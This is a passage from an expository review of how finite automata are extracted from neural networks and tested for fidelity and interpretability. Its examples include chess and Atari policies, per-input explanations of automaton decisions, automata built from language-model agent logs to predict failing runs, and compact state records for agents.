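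Retraining experiments also suggest that the choice of training routes matters more than the training objective. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the random walks for six passes instead of one, and compression reached 0.65. It reached 0.71 when they also trained the transformer to predict its own next internal state. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports much less progress with shortest routes. Training the model to predict eight tokens ahead, with a further adjustment to its internal states, raised compression only from 0.108 to 0.143, and distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285.

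### What a fair test would include

All these studies compare a model with a known automaton. To test an extracted automaton, researchers can substitute it for the known one in the formulas for precision and recall. The scores then measure the extracted automaton's fidelity to the network instead of the network's accuracy on the task.

Some of the test strings should check the distinctions between the extracted automaton's states, since random strings may miss them. This is easy for a small automaton. For any two states of a minimal automaton with k states, some continuation of at most k − 2 symbols is accepted from one state and rejected from the other. An automaton with ten states therefore has 45 pairs to check, each with a continuation of at most eight symbols.

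The test also needs unusual inputs, preferably ones chosen to make the model fail. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on chess games and then played against them. Their strongest opponent always chose the legal move after which the transformer gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. They judged only the transformer's top choice, so they needed no cut-off. The transformers trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time in ordinary test games, but this opponent forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against one trained on ten million random games.

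A transformer trained on 16 million human games looked much more reliable, making an illegal move in fewer than 40 per cent of games when the openings came from its training data. After 60 random opening moves, the figure was 86 per cent. Testing only on typical inputs would have hidden most of this weakness. But because one illegal move was enough to lose a game, this test, like the compression test, doesn't distinguish a missing rule from an occasional slip.

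Testers should also report results by length. Many of the chess transformers suddenly became unreliable once games passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data. An average over all lengths would hide this drop. For the Manhattan models, a fair test should stop at about 100 turns, because they never learned to handle later positions.

Finally, as with the Mess3 transformer's beliefs, a claim about what happens inside the network needs interventions as well as a probe. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the chess board from the activations, then had an opponent choose moves to maximize the probe's errors. When transformers trained on the largest datasets replied with an illegal move, that move was also illegal on the probe's board in 81 to 98 per cent of cases. The activations contained the information, but the transformer's choice of move mostly didn't depend on it. The edits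 to the Manhattan model are better evidence, though they tested only the next turn, not the whole continuation.

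## Whether a faithful automaton is also an understandable explanation

An extracted automaton can leave its reader with little more understanding of a network, even if it agrees with the network on strings of every length and interventions confirm that its states match what happens inside the network.

### Twenty switches, a million states

If an alphabet has n letters, the minimal automaton for the language of strings in which every letter occurs an even number of times has 2ⁿ states. It needs one state for each combination of even and odd letter counts. If two prefixes differ in the parity of some letter, appending one copy of each letter that is odd in the first prefix produces a string in the language, but appending the same letters to the second does not. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, the two prefixes therefore need different states.

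| Letters | States | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the fifth Tomita grammar) | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 |

A factored description, which treats the independent parts separately, is much shorter. It consists of one two-state parity automaton per letter and a rule that accepts the string when all of them are at "even". For 20 letters, that is 20 copies of one small diagram, and the reader has to understand only one of them. Nested brackets of several kinds cause the same rapid growth in the number of states. A factored description may also be closer to the network's internals, since the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on five independent sources represented the belief state for each source separately.

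But two factored descriptions can fit the same language, just as a counter and a stack can both match a single kind of bracket. For strings of a's and b's, one description tracks whether the number of a's is even and whether the number of b's is even, while another replaces the second test with whether the string's length is even.

### States without names

We can name the two states of the parity automaton "even" and "odd" because we already know the task. An extraction method returns only numbered states, and someone has to work out what they mean.

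Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found it very hard to interpret the small Atari machines that quantised bottlenecks produce. The screens that led into a single state of the minimised Pong machine seemed to have nothing in common. Minimisation merges states whenever doing so preserves the policy's actions, whether or not a person would see the merged situations as similar.

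They therefore went back to the machines before minimisation and looked for decision points, which are states where the next state depends on what is on the screen. The table gives one machine for each of five games:

| Game | States before minimising | Decision points before | States after | Decision points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
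| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 11 | 11 |

The two Boxing machines suggest opposite explanations of the policy. The large one has no decision points, so it describes a policy that plays a fixed sequence of moves whatever is on the screen. In the small one every state is a decision point, so it seems to describe a policy whose moves constantly depend on the screen. Both score 100. They can both reproduce the play because this version of the game is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same screens. A machine can therefore select its next move using either its place in the sequence or the screen. Neither diagram shows which of these the network uses. A better test would be to change the screen partway through a game and check whether the policy's moves change.

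In Pong, Danesh and colleagues traced the policy's choices to a decision point with three branches, which it reached once per round. The policy was responding to the ball's starting position, which differs very slightly between odd and even rounds. A tool that highlights the pixels behind a choice picked out the ball and the tips of the paddles, which made the choice look strategic. The machine still scored the maximum of 21 with all but one branch removed. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an even number.

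The machines for all seven Atari games studied scored no lower after every decision point was removed. This shows that the policies didn't need the screen, but they may still have used it, because removing decision points changes the machine. Nobody had noticed that the screen was unnecessary from the minimised machines, although those were a hundred times smaller.

The method gave clearer explanations when the inputs were named quantities, such as velocity. For balancing a pole on a cart, it produced a four-state machine with two decision points. The machine mostly pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right. One machine for landing a simulated spacecraft was harder to understand. It had 1,426 states before pruning and 1,387 after, of which 184 were decision points. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, different episodes mostly went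 through different states, and the method produced no readable machine.

### Why one input was rejected

Someone whose loan application a model has refused may not care about the whole automaton. They want to know what in their application led to the refusal and what they could change. Cuartas Granada and colleagues define an answer to each question:

- A "why" explanation is a set of positions in the string that guarantees the result, whatever symbols stand in the other positions. It must be minimal, so that dropping any position from the set would lose the guarantee.
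- A "how to change it" explanation is a minimal set of positions where new symbols could reverse the result.

One of their examples is an automaton over the 26 lower-case letters that accepts four kinds of string:

- abc followed by one or more d's;
- ab, then any letter from c to z, then one or more e's;
- b followed by one or more c's;
- b, one or more c's, then da.

The automaton rejects accc. One reason is that the string starts with ac, which no accepted string does. Another is that it starts with a and ends with c, whereas every accepted four-letter string that starts with a ends in d or e. Two minimal changes can get the string accepted. Replacing the first letter can give bccc, and replacing the second and fourth can give abcd. The third letter appears in none of these reasons or changes, so it played no part in the rejection.

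Tracing the automaton's path can suggest the wrong reason. In another of their examples, the automaton reads bbbbb, reaches an accepting state after two b's and stays there. The third b alone is enough for acceptance, because this automaton accepts every five-letter string with a b in third place, but a reader following the path would naturally credit the first two letters.

The size of an automaton is a poor guide to how hard its decisions are to explain. An automaton that checks whether the twentieth symbol from the end is an a needs at least 2²⁰ states, so its diagram is useless as an explanation, yet for any string of 20 or more symbols that one symbol fully explains the decision. An automaton for parity has only two states, but changing any symbol changes the answer, so the only "why" explanation for a string of 100 symbols lists all 100, and the diagram is the better explanation.

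Finding one "why" explanation is quick. The algorithm starts with every position fixed and tries freeing them one at a time. A position stays free if the automaton still gives the same result for every string that matches the remaining fixed positions. Finding all the "why" explanations can take exponentially long, because there can be exponentially many. In the experiments that finished, a string had on average 50 "why" explanations of about 11 positions each, and 255 ways to change the result, so someone would have to choose which to show. Cuartas Granada and colleagues suggest scoring each position by the share of "why" explanations that include it. In accc, the first letter scores 1, the second and fourth score ½, and the third scores 0.

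The answer also depends on which changes the definition allows. The automaton above rejects ceccd, and the e in second place explains this if every replacement is a single letter. If a replacement can be longer, the e alone is not enough, and the explanation becomes the pair ec.

These guarantees hold for a network only if it agrees with the automaton on every string the explanation covers. For accc, fixing the first two letters leaves 26² = 676 strings, few enough to test on the network directly. Fixing 11 letters of a 100-letter string leaves far too many to test.

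### What readers manage

Cuartas Granada and colleagues measured how fast their algorithms run, not whether people find the explanations helpful. Danesh and colleagues judged readability themselves. The best evidence about readers comes from signal temporal logic, a related kind of formal description that states rules such as "always stay out of this area between steps 5 and 10".

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of such rules for one team. The participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored about 50 per cent.

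People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Presenting the rules as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such rules interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people.

This is indirect evidence about automata. A diagram that a reader can trace may be easier to follow than a formula, and the task required reasoning about every possible plan, not one input. But using an automaton to check that a network is safe is a similar task.

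Asking people whether they understand is a weaker test. *AutoSpec* (2026) learns safety rules for language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by calling tools. Participants rated the rules 4.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 3.45 for a language model's explanations of its own decisions. The rules have an advantage, since each is built from named conditions and a reader can see which one applied. However, participants saw the correct answer alongside each explanation and never had to predict anything. Siu and colleagues' results on confidence are also a reason not to rely on such ratings.

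### Automata from agent logs

Language-model agents are a good test for automata, because their logs are dozens or hundreds of steps long and few people will read them in full. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) build automata from these logs without looking inside the model. They reduce each message to a short label for the action, such as "search" or "edit". They then build a prefix tree, as Merrill and Tsilivis did, but merge its states by a much simpler rule, which puts all histories that end in the same action into one state.

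Take a log with five steps: user, search, edit, search, execute. The first step is a message from the user.

| History | State in the tree | State after merging |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0 | start |
| user | 1 | user |
| user, search | 2 | search |
| user, search, edit | 3 | edit |
| user, search, edit, search | 4 | search |
| user, search, edit, search, execute | 5 | execute |

States 2 and 4 merge because both histories end in "search". The tree's single path then contains a loop from "search" to "edit" and back. The automaton now accepts logs that repeat this loop many times, as well as the log "user, search, execute", which was not among the logs used to build it. Finally, Cho and colleagues drop any transition that occurred only once in all the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

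Each state is the most recent action, so the automaton always has one state per action plus the start state. It is also always deterministic, since reading "edit" leads to the state "edit" from anywhere. On twelve public datasets, the automata had between 7 and 43 states. These counts come from the researchers' labels, which distinguish 6 to 42 actions, and are not a discovery about the agents.

The construction gives every state a readable name, which the states of the Atari machines lacked. But it does not apply Myhill and Nerode's criterion, so it merges histories whether or not they have the same future. Cho and colleagues' measurements for SWE-agent, which repairs software, suggest how much information this loses. Without any context, the uncertainty about the next action is 2.16 bits. Knowing the last action reduces it to 1.06, and knowing the last two reduces it to 0.80. So the last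 action is the most useful single fact about the history, but histories that share it can still have different futures.

### What the automata are good for

For every dataset, the automata could follow an average of at least 99.7 per cent of the steps in new logs. A high replay score is easy to get, since each step only has to be a pair of neighbouring actions found in the logs used to build the automaton. A one-state automaton that allows everything would score 100 per cent. However, the automata rejected every random log and at least 99.9 per cent of real logs whose steps had been shuffled, so they capture something about order.

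Replay scores are almost no help in predicting whether a run will succeed. To predict failure, Cho and colleagues recorded, for each state, how often a run visited it, how long the run's messages were, how often errors occurred and how surprising each action was. A classifier trained on these features reached an AUROC of between 0.70 and 0.94 on the nine datasets with usable labels. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, and guessing gives 0.5.

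The automaton accounts for only part of the top score, which came from customer-service tasks about phone problems. In a separate comparison on the same tasks, a small neural network scored 0.962 using only how often each action occurred, how long the run was and how varied its actions were. With the automaton's features, it scored 0.969. The automaton helped more on shopping tasks, where it raised the same network's score from 0.747 to 0.800.

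The breakdown by state is more useful than the score for finding out where an agent gets stuck. In one set of programming tasks, failed runs entered the editing loop 8.4 times on average and successful ones 5.1 times. The error rate in the editor was 31 per cent in failed runs and 12 per cent in successful ones.

Cho and colleagues also tried the automaton as a live monitor. About a third of the way through SWE-agent runs, two simple rules picked out the failing ones with an F1 score (which combines missed failures and false alarms) of 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored slightly higher, at 0.914, because 84 per cent of the runs failed. The automaton's features scored 0.66 at about the same point on AUROC, which doesn't reward flagging every run, so they gave a modest early warning.

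### One automaton, four models

The customer-service logs came from four models released in 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One automaton was built from all four models' logs, so its score of 1.000 when replaying each model's new logs is unsurprising. Better evidence comes from automata built from one model's logs and tested on another's, which still scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on average. The models differed mainly in how often they took each transition.

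This is an advantage for monitoring. A company that changes models can keep its automaton, and building a new one takes at most about a tenth of a second. Failure prediction transfers less well. A classifier trained and tested on the same model had an average AUROC of 0.88, which fell to 0.79 when it was tested on a different model.

An automaton that fits four models equally well explains little about any one of them. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and instructions shape the automaton more than the model does. Some of its transitions are rules of the setting. For instance, after the agent sends the customer a message, the next step has to be the customer's reply, whichever model is running.

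The two-state parity automaton also describes every network that computes parity correctly, but it determines the network's answer to every input. The agent automaton only lists which actions have followed which, and how often. If GPT-4.1 issues a refund where Claude 3.7 Sonnet asks another question, the agent automaton includes both actions but doesn't explain the difference.

### Keeping only what the agent needs

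In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) look for a state that the agent can act on. Agents normally receive the full history of a task at every step. Chittepu and colleagues replace it with a short record, which a program updates after each step:

new record = φ(old record, latest observation, last action)

This has the form of an automaton's transition function, but the record can hold text and lists, so there may be a very large number of possible records. The model stays fixed. In a separate role, it also proposes changes to the program φ, and a search keeps the versions that work best.

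The researchers had to decide what "work" means, and they compare three standards. Write J for the success rate with the full history, J′ for the success rate with the record, and B for the total difference between the two agents' action probabilities over a task. They prove that

J − J′ ≤ |J − J′| ≤ B

Suppose one agent searches the drawers from left to right and the other from right to left, and both always find the cup. Then B is large although J and J′ are equal. Requiring a small B would rule out this record, and requiring a small |J − J′| would rule out a record that made the agent better. Chittepu and colleagues limit only the loss, J − J′, to at most a tenth of the original success rate. This is the loosest standard, so it allows the shortest records.

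In tests on ten kinds of household and science task in text-based simulations, the records reduced the text the model had to read by up to 71 per cent. Averaged over three runs, the agent succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time with the records and 80.2 per cent with the full history, a difference well within the noise. Giving the model a similar amount of recent history instead reduced success to 71.9 per cent, so the content of the records matters as well as their length.

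The records are factored into named fields. For moving an object to a new place, these include the agent's location, the object it is holding, the places it has searched and the current phase of the task. If there are 20 places to search, the list of searched places alone can take over a million values. The list is one readable line in the program, but an automaton would need a separate state for each value.

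Chittepu and colleagues also tested whether the agent uses these fields, by hiding one group at a time from the model. Success fell for seven of the eight groups, including a drop of 36 percentage points for the fields that track progress. In the cleaning task, hiding the note of which objects were already clean reduced success from 73 to 4 per cent, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps. Cho and colleagues have no comparable test, because the agent never sees their automaton, which is a description made afterwards.

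A readable program may still explain little. For two kinds of task, the search ended with a program of 10 to 18 lines that keeps the last 40 steps. These programs are the shortest and the least informative, because they don't identify anything the agent could forget. The longest program has 428 lines and 18 fields, and nobody has tested whether readers can use it to predict what the agent will do.

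A record can also be sufficient for success without containing what the original agent relied on. As with Hudák and colleagues' three-state controllers, the result may therefore describe the task as much as the model. When the researchers gave the household records to a different model, Qwen-3.5, its success rate was only 1.5 points lower than with the full history, again within the noise. They warn that this transfer isn't guaranteed, because a weaker model might need facts that a stronger one can infer.

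Suppose a household agent opens the same drawer three times and fails its task. An automaton like Cho and colleagues' could flag the repetition as typical of failing runs, but it couldn't tell one drawer from another if every drawer shares the label "open". If the agent was choosing its actions from a record, an engineer could check whether the drawer was on the list of searched places. If it was missing, the update program was at fault, and if it was there, the model failed to use the entry. But if the agent was working from its full history, the record gives no evidence of why it went back. Explaining that would require a summary that reproduces the agent's own choices. Chittepu and colleagues set that standard aside as needlessly strict and impractical for a model they can only query.
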